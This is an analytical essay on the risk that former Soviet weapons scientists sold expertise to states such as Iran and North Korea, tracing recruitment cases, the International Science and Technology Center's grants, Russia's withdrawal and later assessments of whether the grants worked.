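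Some Russian scientists went to work on North Korea's weapons program in the 1990s, as Yuri Solomonov, a prominent Russian missile designer, acknowledged to a state newspaper in December 2017. He had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing to his profession, but his admission doesn't establish how many went or how much they contributed. The resemblance between North Korean and Soviet missiles doesn't establish this either, because North Korea also sought Soviet parts and drawings. The Washington Post called the evidence that designs from Russia's Makeyev bureau reached North Korea "partly circumstantial".

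Reports that Russia also stopped 36 nuclear physicists that August are less well supported. Accounts differ on whether they were leaving from Moscow or from Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, which reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

### Iranian offers and short visits

A former senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons program estimated that it had employed about 70,000 people. Its institutes shrank quickly in the 1990s. The one at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its staff and 28 percent of its Ph.D. scientists between 1990 and 1996. These figures come from *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology that also collects what was then known about Iranian recruiting.

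Iran offered former bioweapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova up to $5,000 a month, according to a New York Times investigation in December 1998. Iranian delegations usually asked about scientific exchanges or trade, but two Russian scientists said the visitors had specifically invited them to help develop biological weapons. *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower* (Schweitzer, 2000) gives this account some support. Schweitzer, a former executive director of the ISTC, was visiting the same institutes at the time to arrange joint projects with American scientists. He writes that the Times reporters found Iranian business cards at several institutes, and that the institutes' leaders acknowledged the visits but denied any interest in weapons work.

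The approaches are therefore well established, but the evidence that they succeeded is mostly hearsay. Scientists told the reporters that most offers had been refused but at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. The National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group, claimed in 1999 that Iran had hired several Russian experts, some on one-year contracts, and named the organizations employing them. The group was trying to discredit the Iranian government, so its claims need outside confirmation.

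Schweitzer thought that in the early 1990s information was more likely to leak on short, officially approved trips than through emigration. A visitor keeps a job and a family at home and has an innocent reason to travel. In 1998 the director of a Russian institute for plant diseases led a delegation to Tehran and, according to the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, gave the Iranians information relevant to weapons against crops. What the visitors told their hosts would have been harder to verify than the trip.

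Official statistics are little help in tracing this movement. In 1996 Russian statisticians counted 4,084 researchers working abroad on contracts longer than three months, but they grouped the countries that most worried Western governments under "other countries". Schweitzer guessed that several hundred people were in those countries. The count excluded visits of a week or two.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

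Danilenko's case lies between a visit and emigration. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. Officially he was helping Iran produce nanodiamonds, a civilian industrial material, but he also lectured on the physics of explosions. The agency said it had strong indications that he had helped Iran with explosives work relevant to a nuclear weapon.

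The report did not name him, but researchers and journalists soon identified him as Danilenko, a former employee of the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. He told Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear program. Both statements may well be true, but neither contradicts the IAEA, which had described him as an explosives expert.

The IAEA confirmed his presence in Iran in three ways, one of them through the man himself. The civilian project was also a plausible use of his skills. Public evidence does not settle whether he knew his hosts might have another use for what he taught, or how far they would have got without him. A person can transfer weapons knowledge while doing a job he sincerely regards as civilian, and export officials would have had trouble spotting such a transfer in this man's contract.

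### Advice from home and training for foreign students

Experts who advise from home are the hardest to catch, and the evidence about them is the thinnest. *Bioweapons from Russia* calls this "moonlighting by modem" but presents it only as a possibility, though it does mention foreign agents who approached bioweapons scientists inside Russia under cover of ordinary business. The Dubna scientist who solved problems for Iranians by e-mail is a rare specific example, and it rests on one press article. Remote consulting suits calculations and advice on a particular fault, but it is a poor way to pass on skills that have to be demonstrated in person.

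Instead of experts emigrating, foreign students can go to them. In July 1998 the Russian government, citing national security, shut down a course for Iranians at a technical university in St. Petersburg. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, called this route "brain drain through training" and thought it was becoming a larger part of the problem than emigration.

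The closure is firm evidence that Russian officials saw a danger, or wanted Western governments to think they did, but not that the students had learned anything unavailable elsewhere. As Schweitzer observes, many weapons-minded countries already had scientists trained at elite universities in the United States and Europe. They lacked people who had built and tested real weapons, and a lecture course could only partly make up for that. But a course can teach many people at once, and they all return home afterward.

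### Sales approved by a government

Governments have arranged some of the largest transfers, including Soviet help to China's nuclear program in the 1950s. Reports of similar transfers in the 1990s are harder to verify. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines*, a list of transfers reported in the press, includes a 1993 arrangement in which Russian weapons complexes allowed China to recruit as many as a thousand technicians, scientists and engineers. If the report is even roughly right, this arrangement involved far more people than all the known private recruitment by Iran and North Korea combined.

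Schweitzer warned that the Russian security services might interpret the secrecy rules more loosely if officials in Moscow thought the price was high enough. Whether a transfer of knowledge was a leak or a sale would then depend on who was paid. The possibility of such sales also limits what grants to individual scientists can achieve, because a scientist on an official contract has not defected and may not think he is doing anything wrong.

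Private brokers worked in the same market. In 1993 Schweitzer found a leaflet from a Hong Kong company with a history of arranging arms shipments to China. The leaflet advertised "detailed files of hundreds of former Soviet Union experts" in rockets, missiles and nuclear weapons who were willing to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had hired them.

### Why so few cases are known

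People who feared a mass exodus assumed that scientists earning $100 a month or less would sell their expertise to any government that paid many times more. In their RAND briefing, Parachini and colleagues objected that this supply-and-demand reasoning leaves out whatever stops people from selling.

Most of the scientists who received Iranian offers of a fiftyfold raise apparently turned them down. *Bioweapons from Russia* suggests that few Russians wanted to leave their families and live in an unfamiliar culture, even for more money. Schweitzer also cites loyalty to Russia and to the institute, a long-standing wariness of Muslim countries, and a low opinion of the science done there. He expected few people still working at sensitive laboratories to respond to a foreign offer without official permission.

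Buyers were selective too. Schweitzer argued that most of the countries in question already had people to lead their weapons programs and wanted specialists and engineers to fill particular gaps. He therefore thought officials in Washington had been badly wrong to focus on the roughly 500 scientists thought able to lead a program. He put the number of people with useful experience at about 60,000, half of them from the aerospace industry, though a government looking for one particular skill had no use for most of the 60,000.

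Igor Domaradskij had held a senior post at the Obolensk institute and was desperate for work. By his own account, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, and a year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He reported no reply to either. The only source is his 1995 memoir, but few people would invent a story that makes them look so bad. China may have distrusted an unsolicited offer or not needed him.

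The engineers from Miass are harder to fit into this account. About 60 of them agreed to go, even though they had families and loyalties too. Rubtsov had made the decision much easier, because they would travel with colleagues, some of them had already inspected the employer, and a man who appeared to be an official was in charge. The barriers that stop an isolated scientist may be much less effective against a group with a competent recruiter.

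Poor detection must partly explain why so few cases are known. Danilenko spent about six years in Iran, and the public learned of it nine years after he left. Outsiders know about Domaradskij's offer only because he wrote about it. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the main civilian cover organization for Soviet biological weapons, had emigrated by the late 1990s, and a Pentagon adviser could not say how many of them had gone to countries suspected of seeking such weapons.

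Intelligence services may find scientists without learning what they are working on. By February 1946 American intelligence had traced several groups of German scientists to the Soviet Black Sea coast. The groups were large and had well-known leaders, and agents in East Germany were reporting on them. But according to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, American reports still did not show what each group was going to work on.

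Governments also tend to look for hardware. In August 2017 a missile analyst suggested that a North Korean engine had come from Ukraine, probably from the Yuzhmash factory. Ukrainian officials tracked down about a dozen engines of that type in just over a week and closed the investigation. Shuster points out that they did not examine whether engineers had gone to North Korea, although the factory's workforce had shrunk to a sixth of its size in three years. A union organizer told him that many workers had found jobs abroad over the years, including in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. The investigation did not check this claim, which rests on the organizer's word alone.

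The record is good evidence against a mass exodus, because colleagues and neighbors would have noticed thousands of weapons scientists leaving for Tehran or Pyongyang. It cannot rule out a few dozen undetected cases, especially short visits and remote advice. RAND's explanation is probably right for most scientists, but a few dozen exceptions with the right experience could still have done a great deal of damage.

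### German scientists after 1945

Moving experts to a friendly state puts them out of reach of hostile recruiters and gives the host their skills. In 1945 the wartime allies competed for German scientists for both reasons. The United States brought over about 1,600 German scientists and engineers under Operation Paperclip, including Wernher von Braun's rocket team. The Soviet Union sent close to 40 atomic scientists to search Germany, when its only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. The Soviets hired some Germans on contract and took others, like Zippe, from prison camps.

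Oleynikov estimates that German resources saved the Soviet bomb project up to five years. Much of that saving came from captured German uranium, which was enough for both the first Soviet experimental reactor and the first one that produced plutonium. German scientists helped to process the uranium for reactor fuel, contributed to enrichment and trained their Soviet colleagues, but the first Soviet bomb followed an American design. The estimate covers the scientists and the material together, and nobody can say how much time the scientists alone would have saved.

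The Germans' return also benefited the West. According to the National Security Archive, British and American intelligence had a program to identify Germans working on the Soviet nuclear project and find out when they were due back. A country that borrows foreign experts eventually has to let them go, keep them against their will or persuade them to stay.

Zippe's later career also shows the limits of sending experts to friendly states, which must then keep the experts' knowledge secure. He went from the Soviet Union to two Western countries that had strong reasons to guard what he knew, but Khan stole the resulting technology from a company in a third, the Netherlands.

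### The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act and émigré research

In October 1992 the US Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act. It allowed up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet states to immigrate over four years without a job offer from an American employer. Applicants had to have expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or be working on defense projects in those fields. Congress revived the program in 2002 and raised the limit to 950.

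Even if every visa had gone to a weapons scientist, 750 visas would have covered less than a tenth of Russia's core weapons researchers, by the National Research Council's lowest estimate. The act was also worded broadly enough to admit people who had never worked on weapons. It could help individuals with rare knowledge, but the United States still needed a policy for the scientists who stayed. The act also conflicted somewhat with the grants that the United States was preparing to pay scientists to stay home, though both measures aimed to keep them away from hostile employers.

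Far more scientists left through ordinary academic channels. Shiltsev estimates that 15,000 to 20,000 researchers emigrated permanently from Russia in the 1990s and 2000s, about 5 percent of the total, while roughly half of all researchers left science. Between 2,000 and 3,000 of the emigrants specialized in particle physics, nuclear physics and related fields. Many started with a short visit, and there were about three temporary stays for each permanent move.

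Shiltsev measures the émigrés' later standing partly by fellowships of the American Physical Society, an honor awarded by other physicists. From the late 1990s on, scientists from the former Soviet Union made up a steady 6 to 7 percent of new fellows in nuclear, particle and accelerator physics. This is good evidence that the most successful émigrés did very well, but little evidence of how the typical émigré fared. Schweitzer writes that many considered themselves lucky to find any challenging job.

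Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, used citations to study whether émigrés bring knowledge that their hosts would not otherwise have had. American scientists had little access to Soviet research before 1991, so Ganguli tracked how often American authors later cited papers that Russian scientists had published between 1980 and 1990. Ganguli matched the papers of scientists who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002 with papers by scientists who had not moved. The matched papers were similar, including in how often Americans had cited them before the move. If the migrants brought their ideas with them, citations to their old papers should rise after the move.

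Citations rose only slightly, and only for a few years. The effect was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics. Citations reflect the use of published ideas, but a migrant's laboratory skill may help new colleagues without being cited. The small effect therefore neither supports nor contradicts the evidence about tacit knowledge.

Earlier studies that Ganguli reviews found that immigrant scientists had mixed effects on the host country's own scientists. German Jewish chemists who fled the Nazis raised patenting by Americans in their fields, but the arrival of Soviet mathematicians reduced the output of American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects. Newcomers can teach their colleagues, but they also compete with them for jobs and space in journals.

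None of this research measures what weapons scientists took with them. Ganguli's sample comes from scientific journals, where many weapons scientists could publish little. Emigrants were also more likely to have already written papers with foreign colleagues, and Shiltsev traces the particle physics diaspora to collaborations that began in the Soviet period. A bomb designer in a closed city had few such contacts. Ordinary academic hiring therefore mostly gave new jobs to scientists whom hostile governments had less reason to recruit, and left weapons specialists behind.

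## How grants were paid to former Soviet weapons scientists

Weapons specialists who stayed in Russia and its neighbors needed an income, but the first large sum the United States approved after the Soviet collapse began was mainly for dealing with the weapons. In November 1991 Congress approved $500 million from the defense budget, with $400 million to move, store, guard and destroy nuclear and other weapons and $100 million to transport humanitarian aid. The aid became known as the Nunn–Lugar program after the senators who led the effort, Democrat Sam Nunn and Republican Richard Lugar. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman 1998) recounts this history. Alessi and Lehman both sat on the board of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in the 2000s, so they are good sources on how the center operated but less reliable on how well it performed.

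Scientists received very little of the money. According to the National Research Council, the program had received $1.5 billion by 1996, of which $49 million, or about 3 percent, had gone to the ISTC. Another $10 million for a sister center in Ukraine brings the share to just under 4 percent. The State Department then took over the ISTC's funding from the Pentagon and paid for it out of general aid to the former Soviet states. The share was no larger there, at $15 million out of $641 million in 1996.

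Salaries in Russia were so low that paying thousands of experts cost far less than destroying missiles and building secure storage. Congress could therefore have considered the scientists important even though they received a small share of the funding.

### Two years from proposal to first grant

Germany was the first Western country to propose an international fund for the scientists, in 1991. In February 1992, the United States, Germany and Russia jointly proposed the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Anatoly Rubtsov began recruiting missile engineers for North Korea that same month. The European Community soon took Germany's place, and Japan joined. The four parties signed the agreement in Moscow on November 27, 1992, but the center did not open for another 15 months. Russian police had stopped Rubtsov's engineers at the airport before the agreement was signed.

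The agreement gave the center's staff diplomatic immunity and exempted its grants from tax and customs duties. It also let each funder choose which projects to support instead of having to pay into a common pool, so the United States could insist on a high proportion of weapons scientists in the projects it funded.

Alessi and Lehman blame the delay partly on translation. In mid-1992 the text had to be translated into every official language of the European Community, and by the time it was ready, President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were fighting for power. The National Research Council gives more weight to the deputies' objections to the agreement, which as many as five parliamentary committees debated. Opponents argued that diplomatic immunity would enable spying, that the center's currency privileges would encourage illegal dealing, and that Russia's intellectual property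 had too little protection. They also said the rules on monitoring and auditing would let foreigners into highly sensitive facilities.

Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in the autumn of 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. On December 27 the four parties signed a protocol that gave the center temporary legal status, and the center opened on March 2, 1994. Four years later the new parliament had still not ratified the agreement.

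Weapons scientists therefore went through the worst two years without ISTC grants. Staff of the American weapons laboratories began visiting their Russian counterparts almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved, but they had no large sums to offer. The International Science Foundation moved much faster and made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500 each soon after it started in 1992. Each grant was worth at least several months' pay for a typical researcher, but they were for basic scientists, so many weapons specialists would not have qualified.

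During the delay, Glenn Schweitzer, the center's first executive director, worked from rooms that the Russian atomic energy ministry provided at one of its institutes, and his staff prepared proposals before they had permission to fund any. The board approved projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting, in March 1994. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), based in Kyiv, began in 1993 as a sister project, according to Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003).

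### The path of one grant

Alessi and Lehman describe the process for a typical proposal in the late 1990s, using the nuclear design laboratory Arzamas-16 as their example. The laboratory wrote the proposal, usually with several other institutes, and listed the scientists who would take part, with their specialties and experience. It then sent the proposal to a Russian government agency, which had to approve it before it could go further.

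This step protected Russian secrets, but it also gave the government a say in who was paid. Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Physics Today that the nuclear cities "throw some of the people they can't pay onto these grants". If so, a laboratory could put forward the staff it could spare and keep its most valuable designers on weapons work. That may have mattered less than it seems, since a laboratory would try hardest to pay the people it most wanted to keep.

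The ISTC's staff in Moscow checked that the project was technically sound and involved weapons scientists, then sent it to every government on the board. The State Department organized the US review. Advisers from the national laboratories judged the science, several agencies judged whether the project fitted US nonproliferation policy, and a separate review covered possible military uses of the results.

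The American advisers also worked out what percentage of the team were weapons scientists. The United States paid the full cost of a project only if weapons scientists made up most of the team. If it shared the cost with another funder, they could make up less than half, but still had to be a significant percentage. It never required the whole team to be weapons scientists, because those moving into an unfamiliar field could benefit from colleagues who already worked in it.

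The proof of weapons experience thus began with an institute's description of its own staff. An institute that wanted American money had a reason to describe as many people as possible as weapons scientists. The advisers came from laboratories that did similar work and had exchanged visits with the Russians, so they could probably spot a crude exaggeration, but they would have had more trouble telling a leading designer from someone who had worked nearby.

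The board met about three times a year and decided by consensus, so any member could block a project, even one that another government was paying for. After the board approved a project, the ISTC negotiated the details with the institute, and then work could start. The average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months.

The ISTC paid the scientists' salaries directly into their personal bank accounts, tax-free, and the institute could take no more than 10 percent of the grant for overhead. Russia maintained the buildings and covered costs such as health care and housing. Direct payment kept the money from passing through directors and officials. However, the National Research Council found that a director could give a grantee less of the institute's own money to keep pay roughly equal among the staff. A scientist's income might then rise by less than the grant, while colleagues without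 grants gained a little.

Some of the funded work was similar to the scientists' earlier weapons work. In one American project, the laboratory at Arzamas-16, by then called Sarov again, built a test stand for studying how metal cylinders implode, with explosive-driven generators to supply the current. Canada funded another project with $140,000 for the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow to improve devices for detecting smuggled nuclear material. Both projects appear in the ISTC's annual report for 2005. The research was unclassified and civilian, but the first project in particular would have helped its team maintain skills that a weapons laboratory needs.

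### What the funders could see

Funders first learned who worked at a closed institute, and what skills they had, from its project proposal. They could learn more once a project began, because the agreement gave them the rights to monitor and audit it that Russian deputies had opposed. Joint research gave foreigners more access. Scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov ran three experiments together in Sarov on how materials fail under shock. In 2005 Senators Lugar and Obama visited a plant disease institute near Moscow that had once been closed to outsiders.

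Access still depended on the Russian authorities. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel told Physics Today that an ordinary visitor to a closed city had to give 45 days' notice and could be refused even then. Auditors of one project could confirm that the named people had done the agreed work and received their pay, but would have learned little about what those people did on days when the ISTC was not paying them.

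### The accounts of the Ioffe Institute

The Ioffe Institute's accounts for 1991 and 1995 show why modest foreign grants could matter. The director estimated that the budget had shrunk to a twentieth of its former size, and from this the fall in each item can be roughly calculated.

| Item | Percent of 1991 budget | Percent of 1995 budget | 1995 amount as a percent of the whole 1991 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
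| **Income** | | | |
| Academy of Sciences | 33 | 60 | 3 |
| Industrial contracts | 33 | very little | very little |
| Government grants and programs | 33 | 10 | 0.5 |
| International programs | none | 30 | 1.5 |
| **Spending** | | | |
| Salaries | 25 | 65 | 3.3 |
| Research and equipment | 40–50 | 5–7 | 0.3 |
| Utilities and other infrastructure | 2–3 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Scientific materials | 22–33 | 3–5 | 0.2 |

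International programs, including the ISTC and the International Science Foundation, brought in only 1.5 percent of what the institute had once spent, but this equaled nearly half of its 1995 wage bill. Foreign funders could have a large effect with little money because nearly all of the institute's other funding had collapsed.

Spending on salaries had fallen by almost 90 percent in real terms, but spending on research and equipment had fallen by more than 99 percent (last column), and the grants could not make up for that loss. The institute could keep many of its people but had little for them to work with. Experimental skill fades without practice, so even the scientists who stayed were probably losing some of theirs.

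These estimates are rough because the National Research Council did not know exactly what the director had included in his comparison, and high inflation made all such comparisons difficult. The Ioffe Institute was not a weapons laboratory, but similar changes happened elsewhere. At the Kurchatov Institute, salaries rose from 10–12 percent of spending to 60 percent, and 70 to 80 percent of the budget came from outside the government. Arzamas-16 had less success finding other money, which covered barely half of what it said it needed.

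### Projects, people and average spending

By March 1996 the ISTC had funded 236 projects. The most grants went to Arzamas-16, Chelyabinsk-70, the Kurchatov Institute and a Moscow engineering institute. Of the specialists on projects in 1995, 63 percent had worked on nuclear weapons, 16 percent on missiles, 4 percent on biological weapons and 3 percent on chemical weapons. By 2005 biotechnology and the life sciences had become the largest field of ISTC research, with 27 percent of the total.

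The ISTC's *Annual Report 2007* and WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, a 2011 essay on Russia's withdrawal, document the center's later growth. The latest totals come from *Kazakhstan* (Angelieva 2025), a presentation by the ISTC's executive director. The averages in the last column are total spending divided by the number of scientists.

| Date | Projects | Total funding | Scientists | Average per scientist | Source |
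|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 236 | – | over 12,000 | – | National Research Council |
| Mid-1998 | 593 | nearly $175 million | 21,000 | $8,300 | Alessi and Lehman |
| End of 2007 | about 2,600 | $786 million | – | – | ISTC |
| 2011 | over 2,700 | over $850 million | about 76,000 | $11,200 | WMD Junction |
| October 2025 | over 4,700 | about $1.5 billion | 85,000 | $17,600 | Angelieva |

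The averages cover a scientist's whole time with the ISTC, which could be several years, and they include equipment and travel as well as pay. The annual reports show more directly what people received. In 2005 the ISTC paid $43.9 million to 24,984 people for 1.82 million days of work. That averages about $1,760 per person for the year, or $24 a day for 73 days. In 2007 the average per person was just under $2,000.

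These payments happened to be close to the $2,000 a year that Cochran and Paine had proposed in 1992, but the dollar bought much less in Russia by the time they were made. Von Hippel put a typical Russian scientist's salary at $200 a month until shortly before 2003. For someone still earning that, the average payment in 2005 would have raised a year's income by almost three quarters. This was enough to make staying at the institute more bearable, but too little to live on by itself.

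People on ISTC projects spent an average of 73 days on them, and most spent less than a third of a working year. The grants did not restrict what they did with the rest of their time, so a scientist at Sarov could spend it on Russian weapons. In practice, the ISTC paid to retain scientists all year but redirected their work for only part of it.

The number of scientists supported is also a poor measure of how many weapons scientists the ISTC reached, because project teams included scientists who had never worked on weapons. The ISTC had supported 76,000 people by 2011, which is more than the 30,000 to 75,000 weapons scientists that the State Department estimated in 2003 for the whole former Soviet Union. Recent totals are inconsistent. In August 2025 the Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025) still gave a total of 76,000, and Angelieva gave 85,000 two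 months later.

Nearly half of the new project money in 2007 came from "partners", companies and agencies that paid for research they chose. Government bodies provided about 90 percent of the partners' $21.8 million, most of it American, although the ISTC described partnership as an opportunity mainly for private industry. Governments were still paying for nearly all of the center's work 13 years after it opened.

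### Russia's withdrawal

On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the ISTC. The decision left the future of about 350 Russian projects uncertain until June 2011, when the government agreed to let those with approved funding finish. Russia planned to complete its withdrawal by 2015.

Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the center's creation, said that "the mission has been accomplished" (*Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, The Moscow Times, 2011). Russia now had almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its leaders found foreign aid an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s. The Russian government also argued that most of the Soviet-era scientists had died or retired. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that had replaced the atomic energy ministry, was selling reactors abroad and no longer wanted to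 coordinate Russia's ISTC projects.

Security was probably also a motive. According to WMD Junction, Russian officials had long complained about the center's tax exemption and feared that it exposed the country to military and commercial espionage. Deputies had raised much the same objections in 1992 and 1993, when Russia was too poor to refuse the money. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the FBI had similar worries about joint research but that Russia considered the risk higher.

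The financial argument was strong. Payments of about $2,000 a year mattered much less in 2010 than in 1994, and laboratory directors had been telling American auditors for several years that they no longer needed Western support. The claim about retirement was less convincing, because a designer who was 35 when the Soviet Union collapsed was only 54 when Medvedev made his announcement.

Critics of the withdrawal were more concerned about the loss of contact. Ryan said the program still supplemented pay at underfunded institutes and kept Russian and Western scientists in touch. Adriaan van der Meer, the ISTC's director, thought it "very silly" to throw away an investment of more than $1 billion. WMD Junction described the decision as a sign that Russian scientists had lost their political influence. Tens of thousands of them had benefited from the center, but they could not save it once the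 security services and Rosatom wanted it gone.

Other critics had never liked the ISTC and regretted Russia's departure less. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, said it had probably undone its own good work by supporting weapons institutes. By 2010 the funders had less reason to fear that Russian designers would sell their skills out of poverty. But even if Sokolski was right, with Russia's departure the funders lost a regular reason to visit the institutes and know who worked there.

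### The two centers in 2026

The ISTC moved its headquarters to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, a member since 1995. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Norway and South Korea were its funders when The Astana Times reported the move in *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan*. The other members are now Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Canada and Belarus were members in 2007 but no longer are.

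The center is also smaller than it was and does different work. It had 512 regular projects under way in 2005. Some years after the move, it reported 96 ongoing projects at a board meeting in Oslo. Its current priorities include biosafety, nuclear safety, earthquake monitoring and artificial intelligence. The board has approved three Japanese-funded projects, on wild cereals that grow in radioactive soil and on two ways of producing hydrogen (ISTC, 2025). In the autumn of 2026 the center helped to run a conference in Kyrgyzstan on diseases that spread from animals to people.

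In 2007 the first objective in the ISTC's annual report was to give former weapons scientists a chance to do peaceful work. In 2025 Angelieva described its mission as scientific collaboration "for a safer, more secure, and sustainable world" and did not mention weapons scientists. The change makes sense, since few of the original specialists are still working 34 years after the Soviet collapse, but it means that the later totals measure something different from the earlier ones. In Kazakhstan the ISTC spent over $100 million in ten years on projects with more than 1,500 people. That is roughly $67,000 per person, about six times the ISTC's overall average in 2011, and probably little of it was emergency pay for unemployed weapons designers.

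The Ukrainian center kept working through Russia's full-scale invasion. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026), it has put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects since its founding. It has offices in Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan. During the war it has worked with the European Union and the United States to find opportunities for displaced Ukrainian scientists. It also trains emergency workers to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. In 2022 the Russian Defense Ministry accused it of distributing Pentagon grants for biological weapons research. The center and Western governments rejected the accusation.

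In September 2025, American officials took part in a meeting in Moldova where the board of the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine approved $16.2 million for that year. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the center. The official text in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists it among 66 organizations and directs agencies to withdraw "as soon as possible". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says that agencies must also stop funding these organizations. The center still has European Union funding, but it has lost one of its two main donors during a war that has given Ukrainian weapons specialists new reasons to leave.

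The ISTC is not on Trump's list. The center's undated *Governing Board Members* includes an American representative and lists Ronald Lehman, the American who wrote about the center's success in 1998, as chairman. The United States therefore appears to remain a member of the center in Kazakhstan while leaving the one in Ukraine. That could change, since the review of other organizations was continuing, according to the January order.

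## Whether the grants changed what scientists did

The governments that funded the ISTC wanted to stop scientists from selling weapons knowledge to hostile states. The center knew whom it paid and for how many days of work, but nobody knew how many of those people would have sold their knowledge without the money. If almost none would have, the ISTC could have paid 76,000 people without preventing any transfers.

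Such rare events are hard to study even if every case is known. Suppose one unpaid weapons scientist in a thousand would help a foreign weapons program, and a grant halves the risk. The ISTC had paid about 12,500 people by March 1996. A group of that size would produce, on average, about six cases with grants and twelve or thirteen without, a difference that could fairly easily arise by chance. If only one case in ten were discovered, an evaluator would be comparing about one case without grants to one or none with them.

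The number of cases is also a poor measure of the damage. The National Research Council warned that one or two people like the spy Klaus Fuchs could do harm by themselves, so the grants could fail even if they kept nearly every scientist from selling their expertise.

There are so few known cases of weapons scientists leaving or trying to leave that a comparison of the years before and after the ISTC opened depends on which reports one believes. The missile engineers from Miass tried to leave for North Korea in 1992, before the ISTC had made any grants. Pikayev and Wolfsthal, who wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), knew of no later attempt by a large group, but by then Russia had also pressed North Korea to stop recruiting. Danilenko began working in Iran in about 1996, when his former employer, Chelyabinsk-70, was already one of the ISTC's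 main grantees. Pikayev and Wolfsthal also mention unconfirmed reports from 2000 that three experts from a former Soviet state had defected to the Taliban.

Evaluators therefore studied things they could observe, beginning with the work that the grants paid for.

### The 1996 assessment

In May 1995 the Pentagon asked the National Research Council to assess how well the ISTC was giving weapons scientists peaceful work. Committee members went to Russia that November, and smaller groups returned the following May. They visited, or met representatives of, 13 institutes with ISTC grants and talked to about 100 scientists. The council concluded that the center had succeeded in its main task and so had helped reduce the risk of proliferation.

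The committee had good evidence for the first conclusion. At Arzamas-16, its members saw scientists using a laser to detect leaks from gas pipelines and designing containers for explosives. The committee found no sign that ISTC money had paid for military work. But on average the grants covered only about half of a researcher's time, leaving the rest free for weapons research. The committee still thought part-time support was desirable because it encouraged openness and contact with foreign colleagues.

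The second conclusion rests mostly on reasoning. A scientist who can live on a civilian salary has less need to sell secrets, and one with Western colleagues has better places to look for help. This is plausible, but the committee had met fewer than 1 percent of the grantees and had no comparison group of scientists without grants. Grateful scientists may well have been sincere, but they had reason to praise the program to visiting Americans who might influence its funding. The National Research Council believed that the 1,200 grantees at Arzamas-16 came from weapons work but admitted that this was "hard to verify".

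The committee was not fully independent of the program either. The Pentagon paid for the study with Nunn–Lugar money, which had also funded the American contribution to the ISTC, and the center's staff helped plan the visits. The committee still criticized the program, finding that the ISTC had done little to help Russian science adapt to a market economy and that specialists in biological and chemical weapons received too little attention given the threat they posed.

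Two of the visits show how hard it was to tell what the grants had prevented. Arzamas-16 was one of the largest recipients, but the committee thought its scientists were less at risk of recruitment than those elsewhere because the city was remote and the government tightly controlled their movements. The grants may have added little to the protection those controls already gave. Many good scientists had left the shrinking biological weapons institute in Obolensk, and researchers there did not know, or would not say, where they were now. The committee heard nothing to suggest that those who had left were working for hostile states, but it could not ask them.

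### Ball and Gerber's survey

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) did have a comparison group. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes across Russia. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011), a study of a different grant program, dates the fieldwork to 2002–2003.

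Half the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied. To Ball's knowledge, nobody had systematically compared participants in American nonproliferation programs with nonparticipants before. The survey asked whether respondents would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Such work could involve weapons, but someone who said yes might have been thinking of an ordinary university post.

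The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, gives these results:

| Group | Share of the sample | Would consider moving |
|---|---|---|
| Received a Western grant | 50% | 12% |
| Refused a grant or never applied | 50% | 25% |
| All respondents | 100% | 21% |

These percentages are inconsistent. If half the sample held grants, the first two rows give a total of about 18.5 percent. To reach 21 percent, either 30 percent of the scientists without grants must have been willing to move, or grant holders must have made up only about 31 percent of the people counted. The lecture figures may rest on different definitions of a grant holder or exclude different nonrespondents. The article gives the total as one-fifth, which is the safer figure.

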